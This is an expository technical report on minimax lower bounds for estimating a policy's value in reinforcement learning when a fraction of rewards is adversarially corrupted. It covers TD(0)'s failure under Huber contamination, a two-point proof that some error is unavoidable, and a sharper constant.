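# Minimax Lower Bounds for Policy Evaluation with Adversarially Corrupted Rewards

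## Estimating a policy's value, and what a minimax lower bound says

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards it receives as it acts. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every situation. Policy evaluation means estimating how much reward a given policy will collect in the long run. The learner follows the policy, records what happens and predicts the total, without trying to improve the policy. Methods that search for better policies often run policy evaluation as a subroutine, but sometimes people want the estimate itself. Pananjady and Wainwright (2019), in *Instance-dependent ℓ∞-bounds for policy evaluation in tabular reinforcement learning*, give as examples the probability that a power grid fails and the taxi times of flights at an airport.

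The smallest example has one state and one action. Picture a machine that pays out once a day, in amounts that vary but average R. Each day of delay multiplies a payment's weight by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The value of the machine is then

V = R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1−γ).

With R = 1, the value is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. If γ is known, we only need to estimate the average reward R, and any error in that estimate is multiplied by 1/(1−γ) when we compute V. An error of 0.1 in R therefore puts the value off by 1 in the first case and by 10 in the second.

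If no one tampers with the records, the learner can average the rewards, and its error shrinks as the days pass. In the corrupted setting, each recorded reward independently has probability ε, called the corruption fraction, of coming from a distribution that an adversary chooses. The rewards before tampering, called the clean rewards, may themselves be noisy, with variance at most ρ². In *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, Maity and Mitra (2025) proved that for any algorithm and any amount of data, there is a problem on which, with probability at least one half, the estimate misses the true value by at least a constant times ρ√ε/(1−γ).

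In Maity and Mitra's abstract, the unavoidable "small O(ε) term" refers to the squared error and means at most a constant multiple of ε. This is consistent with their lower bound on the value error, which is of order ρ√ε/(1−γ), because squaring that gives ρ²ε/(1−γ)². If ε = 0.01, then √ε = 0.1, so corrupting one reward in a hundred can shift the estimated average reward by roughly a tenth of ρ, not a hundredth, and discounting then enlarges the shift.

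### From one state to many

Most policies lead through many states. Once the policy is fixed there are no choices left, so the actions drop out of the description: each state s pays a random reward with mean R(s) and leads to a next state s′ with probability P(s, s′). These states, transition probabilities and rewards make up a Markov reward process. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present one and not on the path that led there. The value function gives the expected discounted sum of clean rewards from each starting state:

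V(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … | s₀ = s ].

Discounting is also used in finance. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, give the example of a corporation's net present value, which is a discounted sum of its future cash flows and depends on the current state of its operations.

Nobody has to add up the infinite sum. The value of a state equals its mean reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the process goes next, and this is the Bellman equation:

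V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s, s′) V(s′), with the sum over all next states s′.

Suppose state A gives an average reward of 1 and leads to A or B with equal probability, while state B gives no reward and always leads back to itself. With γ = 0.9, V(B) = 0 and V(A) = 1 + 0.45·V(A), so V(A) ≈ 1.82. A process with a thousand states has a thousand such linear equations.

The solution is unique because the right-hand side is a contraction. Substituting two different guesses for V into it multiplies the largest gap between them by at most γ, so under repeated substitution every guess converges to the same V. By the same argument, if every R(s) is off by at most Δ, then every V(s) is off by at most Δ/(1−γ). The one-state machine attains this bound.

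### TD(0) and its limit

In practice the learner knows neither P nor R. It sees a stream of records, each with a state, a reward and the next state. One option is to wait until the full return from a state is known and then move the estimate towards it, which the textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* calls the Monte Carlo approach. TD(0), the simplest temporal difference algorithm, does not wait. After each transition it makes the update

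V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α[ rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) ],

where α is a small step size. The first two terms in the bracket form a target, a fresh guess at V(sₜ) that combines one observed reward with the current estimate for the next state. Take the two-state example with estimates of 1.5 for A and 0 for B, and α = 0.1. If A pays 1 and leads back to A, the target is 2.35 and the estimate rises to 1.585. If A leads to B, the target is 1 and the estimate falls to 1.45. The average of the two moves is slightly upward, towards the true 1.82.

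A table with one entry per state is hopeless when the states number in the billions. The usual remedy is to describe each state by a short vector of K features, φ(s), and to approximate its value by the weighted sum ⟨φ(s), θ⟩. The algorithm then learns only the K weights in θ:

θ ← θ + α[ rₜ + γ⟨φ(sₜ₊₁), θ⟩ − ⟨φ(sₜ), θ⟩ ] φ(sₜ).

If every state has its own indicator feature, this update reduces to the tabular rule. The update resembles gradient descent on the squared difference between prediction and target, except that the target also depends on the weights θ and changes with them. *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (Bhandari, Russo and Singal, 2018) points out that the steps do not follow the gradient of any fixed loss function.

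TD(0) still converges. In the long run its average update has the form Āθ + b̄, where the matrix Ā depends on the transitions and the features, and the rewards enter only through the vector b̄. The limit θ* is the only point where this average update is zero. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved convergence to θ* with probability 1, provided that the process keeps returning to every state without falling into a fixed cycle, that no feature is redundant, and that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. They also showed that the value estimates at θ* satisfy the projected Bellman equation. This means that applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to the estimates once, then replacing the result with the nearest function that the features can express, gives the same estimates again. The distance used to define "nearest" gives more weight to states that the process visits often.

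The limit is the true value function V if the features can express it, and otherwise some error remains even with perfect data. Bhandari and colleagues state that the distance from the limit to V is at most 1/√(1−γ²) times the smallest distance achievable with any weights. That factor is about 2.3 for γ = 0.9 and 7.1 for γ = 0.99. Guarantees for TD(0) therefore often measure the distance to θ* and leave out this approximation error. The lower bound of Maity and Mitra concerns a table of states, where θ* gives V exactly, so the error there does not come from poor features.

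### Sampling error and corruption error

Two sources of error remain, and the first is sampling error, which comes from having finitely many noisy observations. In the one-state machine, the average of N clean payments typically misses R by about ρ/√N, so the value estimate is off by about ρ/((1−γ)√N). With ρ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the error is around 0.1 after ten thousand payments and 0.01 after a million. No algorithm improves on this rate in general. Pananjady and Wainwright proved lower bounds for learners that see one clean reward and one transition from every state in each of N rounds. These bounds also fall as 1/√N, so they approach zero as the learner collects more data.

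The error from corruption remains however much data is collected, because the number of false entries grows in proportion to the number of records. At ε = 0.01, a million records contain about ten thousand false entries, and the adversary can choose them so that two different clean distributions produce the same records.

Ma, Verchand and Samworth (2024), in *High-probability minimax lower bounds*, put both kinds of error into one formula for the simpler problem of estimating a mean. Take n observations whose clean distribution has variance σ², and let δ be the probability of failure that the statistician will tolerate. The best guaranteed squared error is then, up to constant factors,

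σ²/n + σ²ε + σ² log(1/δ)/n.

The first term is sampling error, the second is corruption error, and the third is the extra error that comes from requiring higher confidence. Their matching upper bound needs ε below 1/300, so take ε = 0.001 and σ = 1. At a thousand observations, the first two terms are equal. At a million, the sampling term has dropped to 0.000001, but the corruption term is still 0.001. Beyond roughly 1/ε observations, more data reduce the total error very little. For the one-state machine, dividing the formula by (1−γ)² gives the corresponding bound for V. Maity and Mitra's guarantee for their own algorithm, a robust version of TD(0), has the same form. After T steps, its mean squared distance from θ* is at most a term that falls roughly as 1/T plus a term proportional to ε.

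### What the lower bound claims

Minimax risk measures how hard a class of problems is. An algorithm's worst-case error is its largest expected error on any problem in the class, and the minimax risk is the smallest worst-case error that any algorithm can achieve. A minimax lower bound is a number that the minimax risk provably cannot fall below.

Maity and Mitra's lower bound applies to every algorithm that estimates the value from T records. For any such algorithm, there is a Markov reward process with clean variance at most ρ², and a distribution for the false rewards, such that the value error is at least cρ√ε/(1−γ) with probability at least 1/2. The process and the distribution may depend on the algorithm, but c is a constant. Their proof shows that c = 1/8 works. With ρ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the lower bound on the error is 0.125 for γ = 0.9 and 1.25 for γ = 0.99, for every T.

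The claim becomes false if we swap the first two steps, because no single problem is hard for every algorithm. For example, an algorithm that ignores its data and always answers 10 is exactly right on the machine with R = 1 and γ = 0.9. A lower bound therefore needs at least two problems with different correct answers. Two can be enough, and the proof uses two versions of the one-state machine. The bound also holds for every larger class that contains both versions, since adding problems cannot reduce the worst-case error.

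Why state a probability, when the classical definition uses an expectation? Ma and colleagues give a reason specific to corruption. With n observations there is a probability of εⁿ that every one of them is false. For ε = 0.01 and n = 10 that is 10⁻²⁰, but it is not zero, and in that event the data carry no information about the mean. If the mean could be any real number, the expected squared error is infinite for every estimator in the worst case, and the minimax risk can no longer tell a good method from a bad one. (Known bounds on the mean rewards remove the infinity, since the learner can discard absurd estimates.)

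Even when the data are clean, an estimator with small expected error can occasionally be very wrong. For estimating a mean from n samples with variance σ², the ordinary average attains the minimax risk, σ²/n. Yet for each small δ there is a distribution on which its squared error exceeds σ²/(enδ), where e ≈ 2.718, with probability at least δ. Median of means splits the data into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. With probability at least 1 − δ, its squared error is at most a constant times σ² log(1/δ)/n. For δ = 10⁻⁶, 1/(eδ) is about 368,000 and log(1/δ) is about 14.

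The remedy is the minimax quantile, which *Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making with Privacy* (2026) describes as the smallest error threshold that an algorithm can guarantee with confidence 1−δ over the whole class. Proofs usually use the lower minimax quantile, which *Minimax Quantile Bounds via Information Measures* (2026) defines as the smallest threshold at which some estimator keeps its worst-case failure probability to δ or less. Ma and colleagues showed that the two are equal at all but countably many values of δ. In these terms, the result for corrupted rewards is that no algorithm can guarantee a value error below ρ√ε/(8(1−γ)) with confidence above one half. In the worst case, then, the error is at least that large half the time, so the expected error is at least half that large.

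Some problems are easier than the worst case. If the machine pays exactly 1 every day and fewer than half of the records are false, the median record is still exactly 1, so the corruption does no harm. The worst case can also exaggerate the difficulty of problems with clean data. Pananjady and Wainwright describe a process with three states and noiseless rewards for which the worst-case theory predicts an error that grows as 1/(1−γ)^1.5, while the actual error grows only as 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 the prediction is ten times too large, and a learner who relied on it would collect a hundred times as much data as necessary.

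Local minimax bounds are meant to correct for this by taking the worst case over only problems similar to the one at hand. *Is Temporal Difference Learning Optimal?* (Khamaru, Pananjady and colleagues, 2020) proves such bounds for policy evaluation with clean rewards and uses them to assess algorithms on individual problems. In the paper's simulations, ordinary TD learning did not reach the bound at finite sample sizes, even when its successive estimates were averaged. The paper also introduces variance-reduced algorithms that match the bound up to logarithmic factors.

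## What the adversary may corrupt, and how ordinary TD learning fails

A lower bound holds against a particular adversary, so its powers need an exact description. In Maity and Mitra's model a biased coin lets the adversary act with probability ε at every step. If D is the clean reward distribution of the current state and Q is the adversary's distribution, the observed reward r̃ₜ follows a mixture:

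r̃ₜ ~ (1−ε)D + εQ, with 0 ≤ ε < 1/2.

This is Huber contamination. The coin tosses are independent of one another and of everything that has happened so far, so the adversary can choose the size of a false reward but not when it occurs.

Q is unrestricted. It can produce arbitrarily large numbers and vary across states and steps. In a companion paper on learning good policies, *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, Maity and Mitra (2025) also let Q depend on the whole history. The adversary knows the process completely, including the transition probabilities and the clean reward distributions. The learner does not observe the outcome of the coin flip.

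The adversary can corrupt only the rewards in the records, not the states or transitions. Corrupted rewards do not affect which states the process visits, because the policy is fixed. With enough data, the learner can estimate the transition probabilities P to any desired accuracy, so only the mean rewards remain uncertain.

### Where the mixture comes from

Peter Huber studied this mixture in 1964, in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (reprinted 1992), and cited earlier work by John Tukey. He wanted to estimate one unknown quantity from repeated measurements. In his model, most measurement errors follow a normal distribution, but a fraction ε of the measurements contain gross errors about which the statistician knows nothing. Huber's solutions lie between the sample mean and the sample median.

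Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001) recount two of Huber's results in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*. In large samples, the median has the smallest worst-case bias of any estimator that moves with the data when every observation shifts by the same amount. If the gross errors are symmetric, an estimator that caps the influence of distant observations has the smallest worst-case variance.

Huber assumed that the clean measurements were normal. Maity and Mitra assume only that the clean rewards have a finite mean and variance, which makes the learner's task harder. A normal measurement almost never lies fifty standard deviations from the mean, so a statistician can safely discard one that does. A reward distribution known only to have finite mean and variance can occasionally produce such a value, and discarding it may bias the estimate.

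### Other adversaries, tried on the same ten days

Suppose the one-state machine pays 5 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise, so its mean reward is 1. The table shows ten days of clean payments and what the learner might see under four models called "corruption" or "contamination".

| Model | Ten days of records | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No tampering | 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Huber contamination, ε = 0.2 | 0, 5, 5, 0, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 0 | 2 |
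| Strong contamination, ε = 0.2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Total budget of 5 | 0.5, 0.5, 5.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 5.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 |
| R-contamination | 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 | 1 |

In the Huber row, the coin happened to pick days 2 and 6, where the adversary entered payments that look genuine. The coin could have picked other days or a different number of them. It picks none of the ten days with probability 11% and three or more with probability 32%.

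Under strong contamination, the adversary sees all ten payments before replacing any two. Here it erased the only two nonzero payments, on days 3 and 8. A Huber adversary could do this only if the coin picked both days, which has probability 4%. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) explains that a strong adversary can add and remove data points, while a Huber adversary can only add them.

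Statisticians also study adversaries of intermediate strength. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) defines an oblivious adversary, which must decide what fraction of the sample to corrupt, and how, before it sees the sample. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) describes one that changes the distribution by at most ε in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A machine that never pays is at distance 0.2 from ours, so this adversary can also make the payments disappear when ε = 0.2.

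Because rewards arrive sequentially, strong contamination needs a limit on how many the adversary can corrupt by each round. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (Maity and Mitra, 2024) lets the adversary see everything the learner observes and corrupt at most a fraction ε of the first t rewards, for every t. With ε = 0.01, the adversary can leave the first 990 rewards alone and corrupt the next ten, or save its corruptions for a rarely visited state. Under Huber contamination, where each reward is corrupted independently with probability ε, the probability that ten given consecutive rewards are all corrupted is 10⁻²⁰.

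A lower bound proved against the weaker adversary also covers the stronger one, with a small adjustment. The adjustment is necessary because the coin sometimes produces more than εn false observations among n, while a strong adversary may corrupt at most εn. Bateni and Dalalyan (2019), in *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex*, handle this by doubling ε. They show that the minimax risk under Huber contamination at level ε is at most the minimax risk at level 2ε when the number of outliers has a fixed limit, plus e^(−nε/3) times the largest possible distance between two parameter values. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the exponential factor is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. An error that no algorithm can avoid when a coin corrupts 1% of the rewards is therefore also unavoidable, up to a negligible amount, when a strong adversary may corrupt 2%. For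 large samples, ε doesn't need to be doubled. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) notes that a strong adversary can imitate Huber contamination at level ε if it may corrupt slightly more than a fraction ε of the sample.

The strong adversary's extra freedom helps it more in some problems than in others. It helps little when the task is to estimate the mean of a normal distribution, since Bateni and Dalalyan report that the minimax rates under the two models differ by at most a logarithmic factor.

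A fixed total budget is a much milder threat. Maity and Mitra explain that work on bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, often uses a budget C to limit the total corruption over all T rounds. In the table, the adversary spread a budget of 5 evenly over ten days and raised the average by 0.5. Over a thousand days, the same budget moves the average by at most 0.005, so the damage vanishes as data accumulate. To do lasting damage, the adversary needs a budget that grows in proportion to T. Maity and Mitra cite a bandit result by Kapoor, Patel and Kar for coin-driven corruption, in which the learner's total loss against the best option is at least of order εT, a constant amount per round.

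R-contamination involves no false records at all. It belongs to the theory of robust Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is what a Markov reward process was before anyone fixed the policy, and the robust version asks which policy does best when the real transitions differ from those in the training data. Wang and Zou, in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021), take the next-state distribution p that generated the data and allow the real one to be

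(1−κ)p + κq, where q can be any distribution over states.

They write R for κ, hence the name. The formula is Huber's, and Wang and Zou trace it to his 1965 paper on detection, but here it describes the environment in which the policy will run. Suppose our machine can break down, after which it gives no reward forever. The worst q always breaks it, so its worst-case value satisfies V = 1 + γ(1−κ)V. For γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.01 this gives about 9.17, compared with an ordinary value of 10. The gap of 0.83 is the difference between the true worst-case and ordinary values, not an estimation error. Wang and Zou prove that their tabular algorithm converges to the optimal worst-case values, so their setting has nothing like a permanent corruption error.

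### TD(0) converges, but to a point the adversary picks

Back to false rewards and the coin. Maity and Mitra's Theorem 1 shows what Huber contamination does to TD(0) when nobody has modified the algorithm to resist it. They simplify by making the clean rewards noiseless. In state s the learner sees the true mean R(s) with probability 1−ε and a fixed number C(s), chosen by the adversary, with probability ε. The mean of what it sees is

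R̃(s) = (1−ε)R(s) + εC(s).

The corrupted process differs from the original only in its mean rewards, which are now wrong. TD(0) works correctly on this corrupted process, and the convergence theorem of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy still applies, provided the sum of the step sizes diverges and the sum of their squares is finite.

The limit follows in a few lines. The average update Āθ + b̄ equals zero at θ* = −Ā⁻¹b̄, and the rewards affect only b̄:

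b̄ = Σ π(s) φ(s) R(s), with the sum over all states s,

where π(s) is the share of time that the process spends in s and φ(s) is the feature vector. Putting R̃ in place of R turns b̄ into (1−ε)b̄ + εc̄, where c̄ = Σ π(s) φ(s) C(s). Multiplying by −Ā⁻¹ gives the new limit:

θ̃ = (1−ε)θ* + ε(−Ā⁻¹c̄).

The limit is a weighted average of the true solution and a second point, and the second point depends on the adversary's signals. Its weight is only ε, but it can lie as far away as the adversary likes. To make TD(0) converge to some target w, the adversary needs

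c̄ = Ā((1−ε)θ* − w)/ε.

This is a system of K equations, one per feature, with one unknown C(s) for each state. It always has a solution, because the process visits every state and no feature is redundant. So for any ε > 0 and any vector w, some choice of bounded signals makes TD(0) converge to w with probability 1.

With a table of states the attack amounts to using the Bellman equation backwards. The adversary writes down the value function w that it wants the learner to believe and computes the mean rewards that would justify it:

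R_w(s) = w(s) − γ Σ P(s, s′) w(s′), with the sum over all next states s′.

It then sets C(s) = (R_w(s) − (1−ε)R(s))/ε, so that the observed mean is exactly R_w(s).

Suppose a process has two states, A and B, with mean rewards 1 and 0. From either state it moves to A or B with equal probability, and γ = 0.9. The true values are 5.5 for A and 4.5 for B. To make the learner estimate 0 for A and 10 for B, an adversary must change the mean observed rewards to −4.5 and 5.5. With ε = 0.01, it can do this by reporting −549 on the corrupted visits to A and 550 on the corrupted visits to B. The adversary needs to know P and R to calculate these rewards.

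The theorem depends on signals of unlimited size. If the learner knew that every clean reward lay between 0 and 5, it could clip each recorded reward to that range, and the attack could move a mean reward by at most 5ε. In Maity and Mitra's general model, the learner knows no such range for individual rewards.

### A signal of 100/ε

In the one-state machine the theorem reduces to arithmetic. If the false reward is 100/ε, the observed mean is

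(1−ε)R + ε · (100/ε) = (1−ε)R + 100,

so the mean reward shifts by about 100 however small ε is. With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the adversary reports 100,000 on one day in a thousand. The value estimate converges to about 1,010, while the true value is 10 and 99.9% of the records are correct. Averaging all the payments and dividing by 1−γ gives the same wrong answer.

Maity and Mitra simulated this attack on a larger process, with 100 states, 10 features and γ = 0.5. They drew the rewards uniformly between 0 and 5, added no noise, and set ε = 0.001, so the false signal was again 100,000. They measured error as the squared distance between the learned weights and θ*, averaged over 10 independent trials. With a constant step size of 0.1, the error oscillated widely. With step sizes of 1/t, it settled at a level far above zero.

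The one-state machine shows where this difference comes from. With γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.001 as before, and a constant step size of 0.1, one false reward raises the estimate by 0.1 × 100,000 = 10,000. Each later step removes 5% of the excess, so it falls below 1 after about 180 steps, while the next false reward arrives after a thousand steps on average. The estimate is therefore near the true value most of the time and far too high the rest of the time. Averaged over time, it is 200 too high, which is the shift of 100 divided by 1−γ.

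With steps of 1/t, a false reward at step 1,000 raises the estimate by 100, and one at step 1,000,000 raises it by 0.1. The jumps die out, but the estimate also recovers from each one more slowly, and it settles 200 above the true value. For comparison, clean rewards between 0 and 5 give values between 0 and 10 when γ = 0.5. Shrinking the step size, the standard remedy for noisy estimates, removes the oscillation here but not the bias. The result can even look more trustworthy, because it passes a check that tests only whether the estimate has stopped moving.

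The theorem guarantees this outcome for diminishing step sizes. Without it, ten trials of one attack on one synthetic process would be weak evidence. Q-learning, a related algorithm that estimates the value of each action under the best policy, fails in the same way as TD(0). Maity and Mitra (2024) construct a five-state process in which false rewards in a single state make Q-learning converge to values as far from the true ones as the adversary wants.

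### Unbounded error and unavoidable error

The learner can prevent this failure. Theorem 1 and the simulation of TD(0) both use noiseless clean rewards, so the median removes the corruption, as it did for the machine that pays exactly 1 every day. A learner with a table of states could take the median reward in each state and solve the Bellman equation with these medians, which gives the true values in the limit, whatever the adversary reports. TD(0) fails because it averages, and the influence of a false reward on an average grows with its size. Robust algorithms that limit this influence keep the error bounded even when the clean rewards are noisy.

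Even a bounded error can persist no matter how much data is collected. Fraiman and colleagues simulated ten thousand normal samples for each of several sample sizes and contamination levels, with every false observation equal to 4. From each sample they computed a 95% confidence interval around one of Huber's robust estimates. At 10% contamination, the intervals contained the true value in 91% of samples of size 20 but only 39% of samples of size 200. At 20% contamination and size 200, the figure was 0%. The contamination slightly biased the estimate, and more data narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

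Huber's estimate is also just one method, so its bias does not rule out a better one. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, notes that under Huber's model with a constant ε no estimator is consistent, meaning that none is guaranteed to converge to the truth as the sample grows. This is a worst-case result over a class of distributions, and it does not apply to noiseless rewards. For policy evaluation with noisy rewards, Theorem 1 does not settle whether some error must remain, because it concerns a single algorithm. Proving that some error must remain requires an argument that covers every algorithm.

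## The proof that no algorithm can remove the error

Maity and Mitra prove their lower bound, Theorem 4 of the paper on TD learning, by constructing two processes with different values and giving the adversary an attack for each that makes the corrupted records have the same distribution in both. Any algorithm has only these records as input, so its estimates also have the same distribution in both processes, and no estimate can be close to both values.

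### Two processes with the same records

Each process has one state and one action, like the machine that pays out once a day. The clean rewards are as follows:

- In process 1, the reward is +ρ/√ε with probability ε/(4(1−ε)), and 0 otherwise.
- In process 2, the reward is −ρ/√ε with probability ε/(4(1−ε)), and 0 otherwise.

The mean reward in process 1 is the size of the rare payment times its probability:

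R₁ = (ρ/√ε) · ε/(4(1−ε)) = ρ√ε/(4(1−ε)).

In process 2 it is R₂ = −R₁. The variance in either process is at most the mean of the squared reward, (ρ²/ε) · ε/(4(1−ε)) = ρ²/(4(1−ε)). This is below ρ²/2 because ε is below 1/2, so both processes satisfy the variance limit ρ². Dividing the means by 1−γ gives the values V₁ and V₂, which differ by

V₁ − V₂ = ρ√ε/(2(1−ε)(1−γ)).

The adversary knows which process is running and draws its false rewards from Q₁ or Q₂ accordingly:

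| False reward | Probability under Q₁ | Probability under Q₂ |
|---|---|---|
| +ρ/√ε | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| −ρ/√ε | 1/2 | 1/4 |

To find the distribution of the records in process 1, add the clean and the false contributions. A record shows +ρ/√ε with probability

(1−ε) · ε/(4(1−ε)) + ε · 1/4 = ε/4 + ε/4 = ε/2.

A record in process 1 equals −ρ/√ε only when the adversary puts that value there, which happens with probability ε · 1/2 = ε/2. It equals 0 with the remaining probability, 1−ε. This distribution is symmetric about 0, and process 2 is the mirror image of process 1, so the records in process 2 have the same distribution.

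Now take ε = 0.01, ρ = 1 and γ = 0.9. The rare payments are +10 or −10, the mean rewards are about ±0.0253, and the values are about ±0.253. In both processes the learner sees +10 with probability 0.005, −10 with probability 0.005 and 0 the rest of the time. Over 10,000 days the expected counts are:

| Record | Process 1, clean + false | Process 2, clean + false | Total in either process |
|---|---|---|---|
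| +10 | 25 + 25 | 0 + 50 | 50 |
| 0 | 9,875 + 25 | 9,875 + 25 | 9,900 |
| −10 | 0 + 50 | 25 + 25 | 50 |

The learner sees only the last column.

This attack is milder than the one on TD(0), where the false rewards were 100,000. Here they are no larger than payments the machine might really make, so clipping large rewards cannot remove them without also removing genuine ones. The adversary also draws every false reward from one fixed distribution, without looking at the data or adapting to the algorithm.

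### From identical records to an unavoidable error

The two mean rewards are B and −B, where B denotes R₁. Suppose first that the algorithm estimates the mean reward. The records have the same distribution in both processes, so Maity and Mitra can treat a single sequence of T records as the data from both. The algorithm returns one answer, r, for this sequence. Since B and −B are 2B apart, r cannot lie within B/2 of both.

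For every possible sequence, then, the answer is off by more than B/2 in at least one of the two processes. The probabilities of such an error in process 1 and in process 2 therefore add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least 1/2. Since B/2 = ρ√ε/(8(1−ε)) is at least ρ√ε/8, for every algorithm there is one of the two processes in which its estimate of the mean reward is off by at least ρ√ε/8 with probability at least 1/2.

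An algorithm that estimates the value directly cannot escape this. If its answer V̂ were reliably within ρ√ε/(8(1−γ)) of the true value in both processes, then (1−γ)V̂ would be reliably within ρ√ε/8 of the true mean reward in both, which is impossible. The value error is therefore at least

ρ√ε/(8(1−γ)), with probability at least 1/2, in one of the processes.

In the example this is 0.125. The argument also covers randomized algorithms, because their internal randomness has the same distribution in both processes.

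The probability of 1/2 comes from Le Cam's two-point lemma, which Ma and colleagues use for lower bounds stated with a probability. If the data from two problems have total variation distance d, and no answer is accurate for both, then any algorithm fails on at least one of them with probability at least (1−d)/2. Here d = 0 for every T, so the bound is 1/2. This pair of processes cannot give a higher probability, because a learner who picks V₁ or V₂ by a fair coin toss is exactly right half the time in both.

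Maity and Mitra state the theorem for records drawn independently, which are usually easier to learn from than a single trajectory, where successive states depend on each other. With a single state, the two settings are the same, so the bound holds for both. With a single action, the only policy is also the best one, so the same pair of processes also limits algorithms that estimate the best policy's value. In their Q-learning paper, Maity and Mitra prove that an error of order √ε is unavoidable in that problem too.

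### Why data, computing power and knowledge of ε do not help

The proof holds for any number of records T. Even a learner who knew the exact distribution of the records could not tell which process produced them. Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, describe this as a failure of identification. Different clean distributions are compatible with the same observed distribution, so the problem would remain even without sampling error.

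They also show what the learner can still conclude. If the observed distribution and ε are known, the lowest possible clean mean comes from discarding the largest observations, up to a total probability of ε, and averaging the rest. Discarding the smallest observations instead gives the highest possible mean. In the example, the lowest mean comes from discarding all the +10s and an equal share of zeros, which leaves an average of −0.05/0.99, or about −0.0505. By symmetry, the records are compatible with every mean from −0.0505 to 0.0505. Horowitz and Manski argue that estimating such a range is more natural than picking one number from it, and a learner who reports the range makes no error.

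With limited data, sampling error adds to the error from corruption. For strong contamination and clean data with finite variance, *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (de Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) puts the point where corruption error begins to dominate at about log(2/δ)/ε observations, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 370 observations, ignoring constant factors.

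More computing power cannot remove the error, because the proof allows the algorithm to be any function of the records, however long it takes to evaluate. Earlier bounds for estimating means also apply to any algorithm. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) gives one that holds for any number of samples.

The proof holds even if the learner is given ε, ρ and γ, both reward distributions and both attacks. The only missing information is which process produced the records, and the records have the same distribution under both. Not knowing ε can only make the task harder. With information from outside the corrupted records, such as a few trusted rewards, the learner could distinguish the processes.

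### A sharper constant

The constant 1/8 could be larger, for two reasons. First, the proof counts an answer as wrong only when it misses by more than B/2, although no answer can be closer than B to both means, and this loses a factor of two. Second, the construction uses only about a quarter of the permitted variance, which loses another factor of about four. The following calculation, which is this report's and not Maity and Mitra's, recovers both factors.

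Let the clean reward be +a in process 1 and −a in process 2 with probability ε/(1−ε), and 0 otherwise. The adversary always reports the opposite value, −a in process 1 and +a in process 2. In process 1, the learner sees +a from clean rewards with probability (1−ε) · ε/(1−ε) = ε, and −a from false rewards with probability ε. In process 2 the sources are swapped, so in both processes the learner sees +a and −a with probability ε each, and 0 with probability 1−2ε.

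The variance of the clean rewards is a²p(1−p) with p = ε/(1−ε), which equals a²ε(1−2ε)/(1−ε)². Setting this equal to the limit ρ² gives

a = ρ(1−ε)/√(ε(1−2ε)),

and the mean reward in process 1 is

ap = ρ√(ε/(1−2ε)).

The mean in process 2 is the negative of this, and any answer misses at least one of the two by at least half the distance between them. So in one of the processes, with probability at least 1/2, the value error is at least

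ρ√(ε/(1−2ε))/(1−γ).

With ε = 0.01, ρ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the rare payments are again about ±10, but they occur on about 1% of clean days. The forced error is about 1.01, about eight times the 0.125 in the original proof. The expected error is at least this large in one of the processes, because the distances from any answer to V₁ and V₂ add up to at least V₁ − V₂.

A pair of clean distributions whose means differ more would give a larger lower bound, provided the adversary can still make their records identical. It can do so if their total variation distance is at most ε/(1−ε), the threshold that appears in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015). In each process the adversary supplies whatever the other distribution has in excess, and up to this threshold its share of the records is large enough. The largest difference between the means of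 two such distributions is a modulus of continuity. Maity and Mitra's pair is at distance ε/(4(1−ε)), a quarter of the threshold, and the new pair is exactly at the threshold.

No other pair with variance at most ρ² has a larger gap. Two clean distributions that can produce the same records must share at least a fraction (1−2ε)/(1−ε) of their probability. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, removing a fraction t of a distribution with variance at most ρ² moves its mean by at most ρ√(t/(1−t)). Here t is at most ε/(1−ε), so each mean is within ρ√(ε/(1−2ε)) of the mean of the shared part, and the two means are at most 2ρ√(ε/(1−2ε)) apart.

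The same calculation also gives an upper bound on the learner's error. Suppose the adversary's distribution stays the same over time, and the learner knows ε, ρ and the exact distribution of the records. The learner can then find the range of clean means compatible with the records and answer with its midpoint. Its error in the mean is at most ρ√(ε/(1−2ε)), so the sharper bound is exact for the one-state machine with unlimited data.

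### What happens as ε approaches one half

The original bound stays moderate for every permitted ε, but the sharper bound grows without limit as ε approaches 1/2. With ρ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the sharper bound gives a forced error of 3.5 at ε = 0.1, 14 at ε = 0.4, 49 at ε = 0.49 and 158 at ε = 0.499.

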